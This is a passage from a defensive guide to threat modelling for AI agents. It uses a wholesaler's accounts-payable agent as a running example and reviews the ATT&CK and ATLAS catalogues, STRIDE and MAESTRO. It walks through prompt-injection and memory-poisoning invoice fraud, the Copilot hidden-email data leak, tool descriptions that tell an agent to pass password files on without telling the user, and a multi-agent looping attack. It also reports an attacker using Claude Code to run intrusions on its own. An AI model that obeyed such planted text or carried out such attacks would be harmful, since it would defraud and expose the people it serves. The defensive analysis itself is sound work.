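ATT&CK has also added some material on AI. Hermes Codex, a website on computer security, reports that version 19, released in April 2026, introduced techniques and campaigns showing attackers using AI in live operations, though MITRE's own summary of the biggest changes doesn't mention AI. One addition is the entry on invisible characters that hide instructions to AI systems. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), the thinking behind the release is that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. The new technique Social Engineering, for example, covers manipulation by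 email, by phone or through a helpdesk, so it presumably includes a caller who imitates the finance director, whether the voice is human or synthetic.

AI is much more prominent in version 20. MITRE lists "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the main additions of October 2026, along with a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A campaign entry describes one set of intrusions and the techniques the attackers used in them, so it can preserve some of the information lost when an editor files each step separately.

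### When every step matches

The largest of the audits, Anthropic's study of 832 of the accounts it had banned, shows how much can disappear. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised what each account had done, extracted the attack methods from each summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account, all of which had a place in the catalogue.

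Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or likely consequences were. Most formulas for security risk multiply their terms, so a zero anywhere makes the result zero. Anthropic added the terms instead so that it would notice, for instance, somebody who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how much a case should concern a defender and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

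One attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored 100. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported the attacker's espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure. GTG-1002 ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a computer set up for security testing, and connected ordinary hacking tools to it through MCP. Claude then carried out much of the attack itself. It explored networks, broke in, moved between machines and collected data, deciding what to do next as the results came in.

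According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 stood out because its software let the model link one stage to the next without waiting for a person. Version 18 of ATT&CK had no identifier for this. The number of techniques did not distinguish GTG-1002 either. It used 30, against a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the scores.

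Suppose two attackers use the same 30 techniques in the same order. One is a person who breaks in on Monday and explores the network on Tuesday. The other is an agent that does both in an hour. An analyst who ticks off techniques will get the same list for both, but a security team that takes six hours to respond to an alert can stop only the first.

The evidence that technique counts are a poor guide is a little weaker than it looks, because one of the three parts of the risk score Anthropic designed is the model's contribution to the harm. An attacker who gets the model to do most of the work will score highly almost by definition. Guru and colleagues checked a similar problem by taking technical sophistication out of the score, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. But they would need a separate measure of harm, such as the number of systems each attacker broke into, to show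 that automation makes attackers more dangerous rather than just raising their scores.

The sample has other limits.

- It contains only people whom Anthropic caught using Claude. Attackers who used other models, or who avoided notice, may have behaved differently.
- Anthropic saw what these people asked Claude to do, which isn't everything they did. Attacks on Kerberos, a common system for logging in to company networks, are a staple of real intrusions but rare in the data. Perhaps attackers already have good tools for them and don't need a model's help.
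- Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. It then extracted the kinds of behaviour that ATT&CK describes. A perfect match rate is much less surprising after those two steps.
- The study is about attackers who use AI against other people's computers. It says very little about attacks on AI agents, which are the wholesaler's problem.

Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could represent this kind of behaviour. The study used ATT&CK version 18, so anyone repeating its claim about missing identifiers should first check version 20.

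### What a coverage percentage means

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists threats to systems of several cooperating agents and checks how well 16 published security frameworks deal with each. It was written in response to a request for information from NIST, the American standards institute. OWASP's agentic security project came first with "65.3% coverage", though that figure is easy to misread.

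The 65.3 per cent that Nguyen and colleagues report for OWASP can't be the share of the 193 threats it covers. They also report that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any of their nine categories, so no framework can cover a majority of all 193.

The figure is most likely an average score divided by the highest possible score. Nguyen and colleagues scored each framework on each threat using a three-point scale. If the points are 1, 2 and 3, 65.3 per cent corresponds to an average of 1.96, just below the 2 they treat as the minimum expected. A scale from 0 to 2 fits badly because the average for non-determinism, which they call one of the two most neglected categories, is 1.231, which would be 62 per cent of the maximum.

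If the scale does run from 1 to 3, a framework that ignored all 193 threats would still get 33 per cent. A fairer percentage subtracts the free point first:

**rescaled coverage = (average score − 1) ÷ 2**

| Case | Average score | Divided by 3 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework that covers nothing | 1.000 | 33% | 0% |
| Non-determinism, average of 16 frameworks | 1.231 | 41% | 12% |
| Data leakage, average of 16 frameworks | 1.340 | 45% | 17% |
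| OWASP's agentic project, all threats | 1.959 | 65% | 48% |
| A framework that covers everything fully | 3.000 | 100% | 100% |

Rescaling lowers OWASP's score from 65 per cent to 48, and the two weakest categories fall much further. Even the rescaled figure doesn't measure the share of threats a framework covers. A framework would score 50 per cent if it covered half the threats fully and ignored the rest, but also if it mentioned every threat briefly, and the difference matters to a defender.

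The list of threats needs as much caution as the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems and used a generative AI model to look for threats in each part. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI did the first review, removing or revising candidates that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. A review by one person can catch obvious mistakes, but it doesn't show whether other experts would have kept the same threats.

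The prompts also required the model to explain how each threat differed from the risks already documented for single AI systems. This is a sensible way to look for new threats, but it skews the sample towards threats the catalogues are likely to miss. Low coverage of that sample is therefore weak evidence of how well the catalogues cover threats overall.

Some of the threats also overlap. Two items describe on-screen suggestions that run tools without notifying the user, and two more describe expandable views that hide the full chain of tools. A framework that neglects what users can see loses marks on all four.

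The list is still a good source of ideas, whatever percentage the frameworks deserve. One item covers approval requests that are granted automatically if nobody answers. The wholesaler's agent asks a clerk before it pays more than £5,000. If the request is approved automatically after two hours, a criminal can send an £8,000 invoice late on Friday, after the clerk has gone home, and have the money before Monday. Another item warns that a simple description on an approval screen can hide what the software is about to do. The clerk might see "Pay invoice 1142" and never learn that the account number came from a note in the agent's memory. An analyst can check for both problems in an afternoon.

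Each of the 16 frameworks looks weak alone, but together they cover all but five of the 193 threats, at least briefly. For a small company, reading a second catalogue is probably an easier way to close gaps than inventing threats from scratch.

### New techniques from one agent

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw started from incidents. According to *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), the team matched the events in those incidents to ATLAS and then drew the steps as a flow, from the attacker's first move to the result.

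The team could also see from the drawing which techniques were *chokepoints*, meaning steps that attackers rely on. Blocking one can stop several attacks, including some that nobody has thought of yet. In the invoice fraud, the criminal could plant the false account number through an email, an attached file or a poisoned tool, but in each case the agent has to save the number to memory and later use it for a payment. If the payment sub-agent takes account numbers only from the company's supplier records, all three routes through memory fail.

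MITRE has since published several techniques that apply to agents like OpenClaw. In March 2026 it added an entry on agents that run on a user's own computer, where an attacker who controls the agent can reach everything the agent can. An entry from July, which MITRE already grades Realized, covers poisoned tools that attackers publish for others to install, and lists OpenClaw's own tool directory as one place to find them.

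One product yielded seven new techniques, while nearly 14,000 observations at Anthropic yielded none. The two results are compatible because Anthropic looked at people using a new tool against familiar targets, such as company networks, and ATT&CK has had years to describe attacks on those targets. MITRE looked at attacks on a new kind of target. The editors of the two catalogues may also differ on what deserves its own entry. Still, defenders should expect more gaps in the catalogues where the target is new.

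### The argument for common techniques

The security specialist Brian Donohue argues that attackers keep reusing a small set of techniques. If he's right, past attacks are a good guide to future ones, and a company should defend against the common techniques before it looks for gaps in the catalogues or worries about attacks that nobody has seen.

There are good reasons to believe this. Criminals want money, and a method that worked on the last fifty companies will probably work on the next one. A new method takes time to develop and may fail. Defenders also have limited time, and many haven't dealt with the attacks at the top of every list. A wholesaler whose staff share one password for the email system has a more urgent problem than self-spreading prompts. Security companies often set priorities in a similar way. MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, a conference programme, includes a talk based on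 work at the intelligence company Recorded Future. The talk recommends ranking techniques by how common, harmful and visible they are.

Common techniques can also give away an uncommon attack. Suppose, for simplicity, that a defender has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each technique an attacker uses, and that these chances are independent. The chance of noticing at least one of *n* techniques is:

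**1 − 0.9ⁿ**

By this calculation, the chance of noticing at least one technique is 81 per cent for an attacker who uses 16, the median in Anthropic's study, and 96 per cent for one who uses 30, as GTG-1002 did. The defender doesn't need a catalogue entry for autonomous orchestration, because an agent that chains 30 familiar steps gives her 30 chances to notice something.

Guru and colleagues' data support Donohue on several points. Everything they observed fitted an existing entry. The most common technique was developing malware and other capabilities, which 69 per cent of the accounts used. Disguising files came next at 65 per cent, followed by collecting data from the local computer and disabling defences, at about 55 per cent each. These are all old methods. The most common techniques, and how often people used them, changed little between the first and second halves of the year.

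But over the same year, the share of accounts Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Better detection may explain some of the rise. Guru and colleagues think attackers are also using models more for work inside networks they have already entered. If so, the danger grew a good deal while the list of popular techniques stayed nearly the same, and a defender who watched only the list would have missed the increase.

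Another reason frequency is a poor guide to harm is that high-risk attackers may use uncommon techniques. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, so it would be far down any ranking by frequency. But those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was as good a sign of a high-risk attacker. Recorded Future's ranking would at least account for this, since it includes impact as well as prevalence.

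The invoice fraud has only four steps, so the formula above gives a much lower chance of noticing it, 34 per cent. Even this is probably too high, because every step looks like normal work. An email arrives, and the agent reads it, saves a note and pays a bill. When an attacker moves fast, noticing one step out of 30 helps only if somebody can act before the last one.

Donohue's argument depends on having records of past attacks. Company networks have plenty, and a defender with one free day should spend it on the common techniques. Agents with memory and payment tools have only a few years of records, mostly of demonstrations by researchers, and the attacks that will be common in 2028 may not have happened yet. The wholesaler should use Donohue's approach for its email and passwords, and look for attacks on its agent that the catalogues leave out.

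### Sorting the gaps

Different gaps need different remedies, so the analyst should sort them before deciding what to do. For each event that the catalogue doesn't fully cover, she can go through the following steps and stop at the first that fits.

1. **Look again.** Search the newest release and at least one other catalogue, trying older names for the same thing. If an entry covers the event, there is no gap. Write down the entry's number and the release.
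2. **Ask whether it could happen without an attacker.** If it could, the gap is a *missing threat source*. The £9,000 bill that the agent splits in two is an example. The analyst should add the agent itself to her list of possible causes, and check that each limit works when nobody is trying to break it. The bank could enforce the £5,000 limit on the total paid to a supplier each day, for instance, which would catch the split payment.
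3. **Look up each step separately.** If every step has an entry but nothing connects them, the gap is a *missing combination*. The delayed invoice fraud belongs here, and so does most of what GTG-1002 did. More entries for single steps won't help. The analyst should write out the whole path and find the point where one defence would break it.
4. **Look for the same method against a different kind of system.** If she finds one, the gap is a *missing target*. ATT&CK, for example, has an entry for stealing the browser cookies that keep a user logged in. MITRE added a version to ATLAS only in June 2026, to cover chat interfaces, agents and the consoles that control them. An analyst who spotted this gap in May could have borrowed the defences from the older entry and checked that they worked for her agent.
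5. **Treat whatever is left as a *missing technique*.** Until June 2026, the use of a public AI assistant's web page to pass orders to malware was one of these. There is no entry to borrow from, so she has to describe the method herself, test whether it works, and give it a name that her colleagues can use. If it works on a realistic system, she can also submit it to ATLAS.

The analyst could classify some events as either a missing technique or a missing target. When the mail sub-agent passes on a false account number, only the target, a message between two sub-agents, is new. Feeding false data to a program that trusts its source is a very old method. She could still call the event a missing technique, because the ATLAS definition of lateral movement doesn't quite describe it. But calling it a missing target points her to an equally old remedy, having the payment sub-agent check the number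 against the supplier records before it pays.

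## Mapping the agent system and its paths of influence

An analyst can't list an event that her diagram has no way to show. Most software diagrams show where data goes. For an agent, the diagram also needs to show whose words can change what the agent does, when those words take effect, and what the agent has the authority to do in response.

### The accounts-payable agent

Suppose the wholesaler replaces its orchestrator and three sub-agents with a single accounts-payable agent. The new agent reads suppliers' emails and invoices, compares them with purchase orders, remembers details about each supplier, and pays through a payment tool. It still needs a clerk's approval for payments above £5,000. A few months later, the wholesaler adds one sub-agent, which researches suppliers on the web and reports back.

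The analyst draws the components first, then the stored information, credentials, data flows and trust boundaries. The table below covers the first three, and its last column adds information that an ordinary diagram lacks.

| Part | What it does or holds | Credential | Whose words can end up there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Receives invoices and sends replies | Login for the mail account | Anybody who knows the address |
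| Purchase-order system | Holds orders and deliveries | Read-only key | Staff, and suppliers whose catalogue descriptions staff copy into orders |
| Payment tool | Moves money from the company's account | Bank key | The tool's maker, who writes its description |
| Memory | Holds notes on suppliers, including account numbers | None of its own | Anybody whose text the agent has read |
| Approval screen | Shows a clerk each payment above £5,000 | The clerk's login | The agent, which writes the summary |
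| Research sub-agent | Opens web pages and writes reports | None | Anybody with a website, and the main agent |

Arrows run from the mailbox, the purchase-order system and memory into the agent's context. Others run from the agent to the payment tool, the clerk, the suppliers and memory. The agent sends requests to the sub-agent, which sends its own requests to the open web, receives pages in return and reports back to the agent.

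The trust boundaries go on the map last. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists seven places to look for them. Five matter most here: where outside content enters the context, where retrieved documents reach the agent, where memory enters a new session, where the agent calls a tool, and where one agent passes text to another. The other two are where the agent reaches the computer that runs its code and where a developer installs something from a public registry.

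A trust boundary drawn on a diagram can be ambiguous, though. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) point out in *Security Threat Modeling* that engineers use trust boundaries to mean at least three things: a change in privilege, an assumption about where the attacker is, or which machines share a network. The accounts-payable agent and its payment tool may run on the same server, so an engineer thinking about networks would draw no line between them, even though the tool turns the agent's text into a payment. The analyst should write beside each line what changes there.

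She should also note how far the company trusts the other side. *ToolMinimize* (2026) treats the boundary between user and agent as trusted and the boundary between agent and tool as semi-trusted. It treats trust between agents as variable, because the user agreed to deal only with the main agent. The wholesaler's clerk may not know that the research sub-agent exists.

### What an ordinary data-flow diagram misses

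Threat modellers usually map a system with a data-flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores, data flows and trust boundaries. Methods such as STRIDE start from this diagram. Sion and colleagues say it is popular because it is simple enough for people with no training in software engineering to help draw one in a short workshop. They also argue that it leaves out much of what a security analyst needs, so important assumptions go undocumented.

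A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, CVE-2025-32711, illustrates the problem. According to *Every Component Passed Review*, by the security architect Christian Schneider, researchers at Aim Labs sent a user an email containing invisible text. The user didn't have to open it. Days later, when the user asked Copilot to summarise recent emails, it fetched the hostile one along with the rest. The hidden text led Copilot to produce an image link whose address contained the contents of a sensitive email. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent those contents to the attacker.

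A data-flow diagram of Copilot would have contained every part of this attack. The mail system accepted an email, the search function found it, the model wrote an answer, and the browser loaded an image. Each component did its job and could have passed its own review. But the diagram would not have shown that a stranger's email could control the answer. An ordinary diagram of the accounts-payable agent would omit the same kind of influence in four places, and the analyst can add a mark for each.

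Sion and colleagues noted in 2020 that data-flow diagrams don't show whether a program treats data as data or as code. Their example was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for something like a name. Programmers can usually prevent this by keeping commands and data separate. With an agent, however, everything in the context can affect what happens next. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) therefore treats the movement of information and the movement of instructions as a single "task flow". The analyst can draw every arrow that ends in a model's context as a double line, whatever the designers meant it to carry. For the accounts-payable agent, this includes the invoice amount as well as the covering email.

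**State that outlives a session.** A data store on a diagram doesn't show when entries are written or read. In Schneider's example, a summary that one user writes on Tuesday becomes context for another user on Friday. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a way to trace where an agent's memories came from, separates the store from the recall step that selects entries for the next prompt. The analyst should do the same by drawing one arrow for writing and another for recall, and should note beside them what can trigger each and how long an entry lasts.

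What an agent recalls from memory can change how it acts as well as the facts it uses. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes attacks in which corrupted memories alter which tools an agent selects and in what order. Such an attack can work even if the designers stored the company's policies separately from the user's preferences, because the agent consults both when it plans. For example, a note that a supplier "has already passed all checks" might lead the agent to skip the purchase-order lookup, even though the note contains no false account number or obvious command.

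**Tool descriptions that steer choices.** A tool's description reaches the model before any request is made, but an ordinary diagram shows only the request and the result. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) warns that every other part of the tool's specification can influence the agent too. In one of Schneider's examples, the description of a tool that checks for outdated software includes an extra paragraph about a security audit. For this supposed audit, the agent must read files of passwords and keys and pass their contents to the tool without telling the user. The same trick would work with a purchase-order tool whose description required the agent to include the supplier's bank details in each search. The analyst should draw an arrow from each tool's maker to the model's context and record which version of the description somebody last read.

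**Authority passed by delegation.** The research sub-agent has no bank key, and a diagram would show only that it sends a report to the main agent. But if the report contains a false account number, the main agent can use its own key to pay that account. It would then be what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority for an attacker who lacks it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that delegation can continue down a chain of agents, each of which an attacker might target. Schneider looks for what he calls a trust bridge, where the agent most exposed to outsiders can reach the most powerful agent through ordinary messages. The wholesaler created one when it added the sub-agent. Each arrow between agents therefore needs a label stating who made the original request and what the receiving agent may do about it.

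### Keeping the diagram readable

Marks like these complicate the diagram. Faily, Scandariato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* that enriching the diagrams endangers the simplicity that makes people adopt them. Larger teams may want a formal notation, such as the one in *Describing Agentic AI Systems with C4* (2026), which adapts an existing software architecture notation to agents. A small company would probably do better with the four marks on one page and the remaining details in a table.

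*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) provides a good checklist for that table. It extends the software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program, to cover what an agent has permission to do. The fields include the source of each tool, the scope of each credential, how long memory lasts, which actions need approval, what agents may delegate, and which events the software logs. A list of components would show that the wholesaler's agent includes a mail library, but not whether the agent may send an email without approval.

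Dutta and Moharir report that their format revealed every category of risk they looked for in 13 open-source agents, while an ordinary software inventory revealed about a tenth. The comparison favours their format, because they designed it to hold the information that those categories require. Their software also caught all 33 changes that they made to the agents' records, such as removing an approval step. This is useful if staff keep the records up to date, but the software won't catch a permission that somebody adds without recording it.

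### When hostile content takes effect

The diagram now shows where hostile content can enter, but the analyst also needs to know when it can take effect. Truong-Le and colleagues have collected the most useful evidence on this. They screened 186 candidate sources published up to July 2026 and kept 98, including academic papers, security advisories and incident reports. From these they extracted 284 separate attacks. They counted two attacks as separate if they differed in mechanism or entry point, but not if they differed only in wording or target model.

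They divide an attack into six stages, which fit the invoice fraud as follows.

1. **Insertion.** On 6 April, the criminal's invoice arrives with hidden text in the attachment.
2. **Exposure and selection.** The agent opens the attachment.
3. **Interpretation and planning.** The agent treats the hidden text as a request to update its notes.
4. **Activation and action.** On 27 April, the agent recalls the note and pays the wrong account.
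5. **Persistence and propagation.** The false note remains in memory, ready for the next invoice.
6. **Detection, containment and recovery.** On 10 June, a technician finds the note and deletes it.

The stages don't always come in this order. Here, the false note persists in memory for three weeks before the agent makes the payment. An analyst should therefore use the list to check for missing steps and put her own dates on them. In this case, the dates show that a filter on incoming mail can catch the attack only on 6 April, when no money is moving. A check on payments can catch it three weeks later, but there is no hostile email to see at that point.

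Truong-Le and colleagues also sort the attacks into eight classes by the mechanism that makes each one work. The last column below applies these classes to the wholesaler.

| Class | Attacks | Sources | Where to look on the wholesaler's diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 | Emails, invoices and web pages |
| Tools, MCP and the action layer | 70 | 21 | Tool descriptions and results |
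| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | 21 | Notes on suppliers |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 12 | Messages to and from the sub-agent |
| Backdoors that wait for a trigger | 19 | 14 | The model itself, and anything else the company gets ready-made |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 10 | The sub-agent's browser |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 | 17 | Add-ons and software packages |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | 4 | The plan for a payment run |

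The sources column adds up to more than 98 because some sources describe attacks from several classes. An analyst can also use the table to check her diagram for omissions, such as the model's supplier or the add-ons.

Many of these attacks take effect some time after they arrive. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval, 31 activate when the agent later retrieves or recalls the poisoned content, and 53 of the 70 attacks on tools activate when the agent selects or calls a tool. A test that sends the agent one hostile email and checks only its next reply would miss most of the memory attacks.

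These figures describe what people have published, and Truong-Le and colleagues say that the figures don't measure how often attacks happen. Researchers choose subjects that are new or easy to test, and the average source in the review supplied about three attacks. The review found 70 attacks on tools and 34 on memory, but this doesn't show that attacks on the wholesaler's tools are twice as likely as attacks on its memory.

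Some of the patterns also follow from the definitions. All 19 backdoor attacks activate on a trigger, and all 18 multi-agent attacks spread from agent to agent, but Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that they partly defined the two classes that way. The memory figure probably has the same problem to some extent. An attack belongs in that class only if it can't work without the poisoned store, so we would expect most to activate on recall. The tool figure is a little more informative, since 17 of the 70 attacks activate at some other moment. The review is useful to the wholesaler because it shows which entry points and activation moments researchers have found, so she can look for each of them in her own system.

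### Counting the paths

The analyst can now combine what she has drawn. A *path of influence* starts where hostile content enters, continues to the moment when it takes effect, and ends with something the agent has the power to do. The number of candidates is:

**candidate paths = insertion points × activation moments × powers**

| | Before the sub-agent | Added with the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
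| Insertion points | Email text; invoice attachments; tool descriptions; tool results | Web pages; the sub-agent's reports |
| Activation moments | On reading, during the same task; on recall from memory, in a later task | On handover, when one agent acts on text from the other |
| Powers | Pay a supplier; change a note in memory; send an email | Open a web page |
| Candidate paths | 4 × 2 × 3 = **24** | 6 × 3 × 4 = **72** in total |

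Web pages and reports are separate paths of influence because the main agent sees only the report. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong et al., 2026) also treats messages between agents as a separate channel, alongside tool output and shared memory. A report can be wrong even when no page is misleading, since a summary may drop a condition or confuse two companies with similar names.

The sub-agent raised the number of items from 9 to 13 but tripled the number of paths. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, the attack surface grows with the product of an agent's additions "rather than their sum". Of the 48 new paths, 24 start at the four old insertion points, so a team that reviewed only the new web pages and reports would miss them. For example, hidden text in an invoice could make the main agent send the sub-agent to a web address that contains a supplier's bank details,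 which the website's owner could then read in the site's logs.

There is some experimental evidence that adding agents creates new paths of influence. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) gave the same web tasks to a single agent and to a group of agents, with the same model, tools and browser. In their Telephone Loop attack, a web page gets the agents to reveal their roles, then uses these to make them hand a task back and forth until they run out of time or money. The attack did nothing to single agents. Against groups running three of the four models tested, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time on average, while the fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected it 92 per cent of the time. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the success rates may be out of date, but the attack still needs more than one agent to work.

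The Telephone Loop isn't among the wholesaler's 72 paths, because wasting money on computing isn't among the four powers. If the analyst adds it as a fifth, the total rises to 90. Separating the moment when an agent chooses a tool from the moment when it reads other text would raise the original 72 to 96. Because the count depends on how finely she divides things, it is useful for comparing two versions of one system drawn in the same way, but not for comparing two companies.

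### Crossing out and reading what is left

The diagram shows why many candidate paths are impossible. The main agent can't open web pages itself, so a path can end with opening a page only after a handover, which removes ten paths. The sub-agent can't pay, write to memory or send email, so a web page can't cause any of these actions at the moment the sub-agent reads it. This removes three more. Reading a report is the same event as a handover, so four paths are duplicates. Removing these as well leaves 55.

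Other paths depend on facts that the analyst has to look up. If the wholesaler's staff wrote the product descriptions in purchase orders themselves, instead of copying them from suppliers' catalogues, ten of the remaining paths would require an insider. She should write the reason beside every path she crosses out, because it may later stop being true. For example, giving the sub-agent access to the payment tool would reopen the path straight from a web page to a payment.

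Even with some impossible entries, the list is short enough to use, unlike the 800 million possible chains of ATLAS techniques. An analyst who spends five minutes on each of the 55 paths can finish in under five hours. The list also keeps connections that a catalogue loses. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, argue that sorting threats by a single feature, such as the component affected, can hide how an attack moves through a system. Their own scheme links the component affected, the boundary crossed and the security property violated, but unlike a path, it doesn't record the order of events. The invoice fraud, which needed four separate ATLAS entries, is one line on the wholesaler's list: *invoice attachment, on recall, pay a supplier*.

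The list covers only paths that start with outside content, so it leaves out the £9,000 bill that the agent split in two because a clerk was in a hurry. It also doesn't show which paths are likely or how much the wholesaler could lose.

Its main use is to make the analyst consider combinations she would otherwise miss. One example is *email text, on handover, pay a supplier*, which is a possible path even though the sub-agent can't pay anybody. A criminal might write to say that a supplier has changed banks, and include a new account number. The email contains no hidden text or instructions to the agent. The agent reasonably asks the sub-agent to check the claim, and includes the number in its request. The sub-agent finds the supplier's website, confirms that the company exists, and writes a report that repeats the account number. The main agent now has the number from two apparent sources,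 the email and the report, and pays the next invoice into the criminal's account.

The second source is only a copy of the first. The analyst can show this on the diagram by following the account number backwards along the arrows, from the payment to the report, then to the agent's own request, and then to a stranger's email.

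## Listing threats component by component

Some threats don't fit on the analyst's list of 55 paths. For example, the company might keep no log of changes to memory, or the agent might fail to recall a note when it needs one. The analyst can find many of these threats by asking the same few questions about each component on her diagram. The questions cover general ways a system can fail, so she can ask them about an agent that nobody has attacked.

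The best-known set of questions is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Since 2025, several groups have published methods made for agents, usually arguing that STRIDE is no longer enough.

### STRIDE on the memory store and a message

STRIDE is Microsoft's threat modelling method, named with an acronym for six categories of threat. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, divide it into four steps. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram and writes down security assumptions, decides which categories apply to each element of the diagram, looks for specific threats in each category, and documents the findings. For the third step, Microsoft supplied 12 "threat trees", branching checklists of the ways a general threat such as tampering could occur.

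The table below applies all six categories to the accounts-payable system's memory store and to the messages between its main agent, which acts as an orchestrator, and its research sub-agent.

| Category | Meaning | Threat to the memory store | Threat to the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or program | A supplier's email leads the agent to save a note that begins "The accounts manager has decided" | A web page contains text laid out like a request from the main agent, and the sub-agent obeys it |
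| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Text in an invoice replaces a supplier's account number | A web page gets the sub-agent to leave a fraud warning out of its report |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | The agent overwrites an old note, so nobody can prove which email changed it | The main agent keeps only the report's conclusion, so nobody can trace a claim to a web page |
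| Information disclosure | Obtaining private information | A supplier asks about its own terms, and the agent quotes a note on a competitor's prices | The main agent puts bank details in a research request, and the sub-agent types them into a search engine |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | New notes crowd out an important warning | A website responds so slowly that the report arrives after the payment run |
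| Elevation of privilege | Gaining authority one shouldn't have | A warehouse worker, who can't change payment terms, tells the agent to pay a supplier in advance, and it remembers | The sub-agent has no bank key, but its report persuades the main agent to make a payment |

An analyst who followed Microsoft's standard chart would skip half of these. The chart, which Scandariato and colleagues reproduce, applies all six categories only to processes, meaning running programs. For data stores and data flows, it lists only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. That saves time with an ordinary database, which works the same way even if a stored note falsely claims to come from the accounts manager. But the text in a store or message can change what an agent does next. A careful analyst might still find the missing threats when examining the main agent, which is a process, but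 it seems safer to check all six categories wherever text ends up in a model's context.

She can find an attack without a catalogue by considering how denial of service would apply to the agent's memory. Denial of service usually means that a website or server stops responding. For a memory store, she can ask how a note might be unavailable when the agent needs it. Suppose the software gives the agent the five most recent notes about a supplier before each payment. One note on Harlow Paper is a warning that a criminal has been impersonating the company and that staff must phone before accepting a new account number. The criminal sends a dozen routine emails about Harlow Paper's pallet sizes and holiday closures, and the agent saves a note on each. When the criminal then asks for a change of account, the warning is no longer among the five most recent notes, so the agent doesn't see it.

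Nobody has altered or deleted anything, and every note in the store could be true. A filter for hidden instructions would find nothing. The analyst found the threat by combining one general category with one design detail, the five-note limit.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

STRIDE helps only with the elements on the diagram. An analyst can use MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) to look for elements she forgot to draw. Huang (2025) published it through the Cloud Security Alliance in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. The analyst assigns each part of her system to one of seven layers, considers the threats to each layer, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. Finally, she rates the risks, plans defences, and puts them in place while watching for new threats.

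| Layer | What it covers | The wholesaler's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, other agents and marketplaces | The clerk, the suppliers and the research sub-agent |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to every layer, including AI security tools | Logins and the £5,000 limit |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | The record of payments and notes |
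| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines that run the agent | A rented server |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software used to build the agent | The program that runs the planning loop and calls tools |
| 2. Data operations | Stored data and the means of retrieving it | Memory and purchase orders |
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI model | The language model, which another company supplies |

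The wholesaler's diagram has no server and no log. The threats Huang lists for layer 5 include attackers who feed false data to a monitoring system, and logs that expose private information. The analyst should therefore add the log to her diagram, find out who can edit it, and check whether it contains suppliers' bank details. A technician investigating a fraud would rely on that log, so an attacker who could change it might hide the fraud.

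In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, an attacker breaks into the software container that runs an agent (layer 4) and puts false data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The model is then trained on that data in its next update, which corrupts the model (layer 1). An analyst who reviewed each layer separately could easily miss the connection.

MAESTRO is also partly a list of known attacks. Huang lists 50 threats across the seven layers. Many come from earlier machine learning research, such as copying a model by sending it many queries. Others are STRIDE categories applied to a layer, and denial of service appears in four of the seven. For layer 2, Huang includes poisoned training data and compromised retrieval systems but not notes that an agent writes for itself, so someone who only checked for the listed threats could miss the wholesaler's biggest problem.

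The layers have since changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which went out for public review in June 2026, has ten layers in three groups. Anyone who writes "layer 5" in a threat model should therefore specify the version.

### MAESTRO on a network-monitoring agent

The most detailed test of MAESTRO on a working system comes from Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), who describe it in *Securing Agentic AI*. They built an agent that watches network traffic, uses a language model to reason about anything unusual, and adjusts its own settings in the light of past events. They listed ten threats, assigned each to a layer, and scored it from 1 to 3 on likelihood, impact and exploitability (how easily an attacker could carry it out):

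**risk = likelihood × impact × exploitability**

The highest possible score is 27, and only resource exhaustion reached it. Goal manipulation and knowledge-base poisoning had the lowest score, 9.

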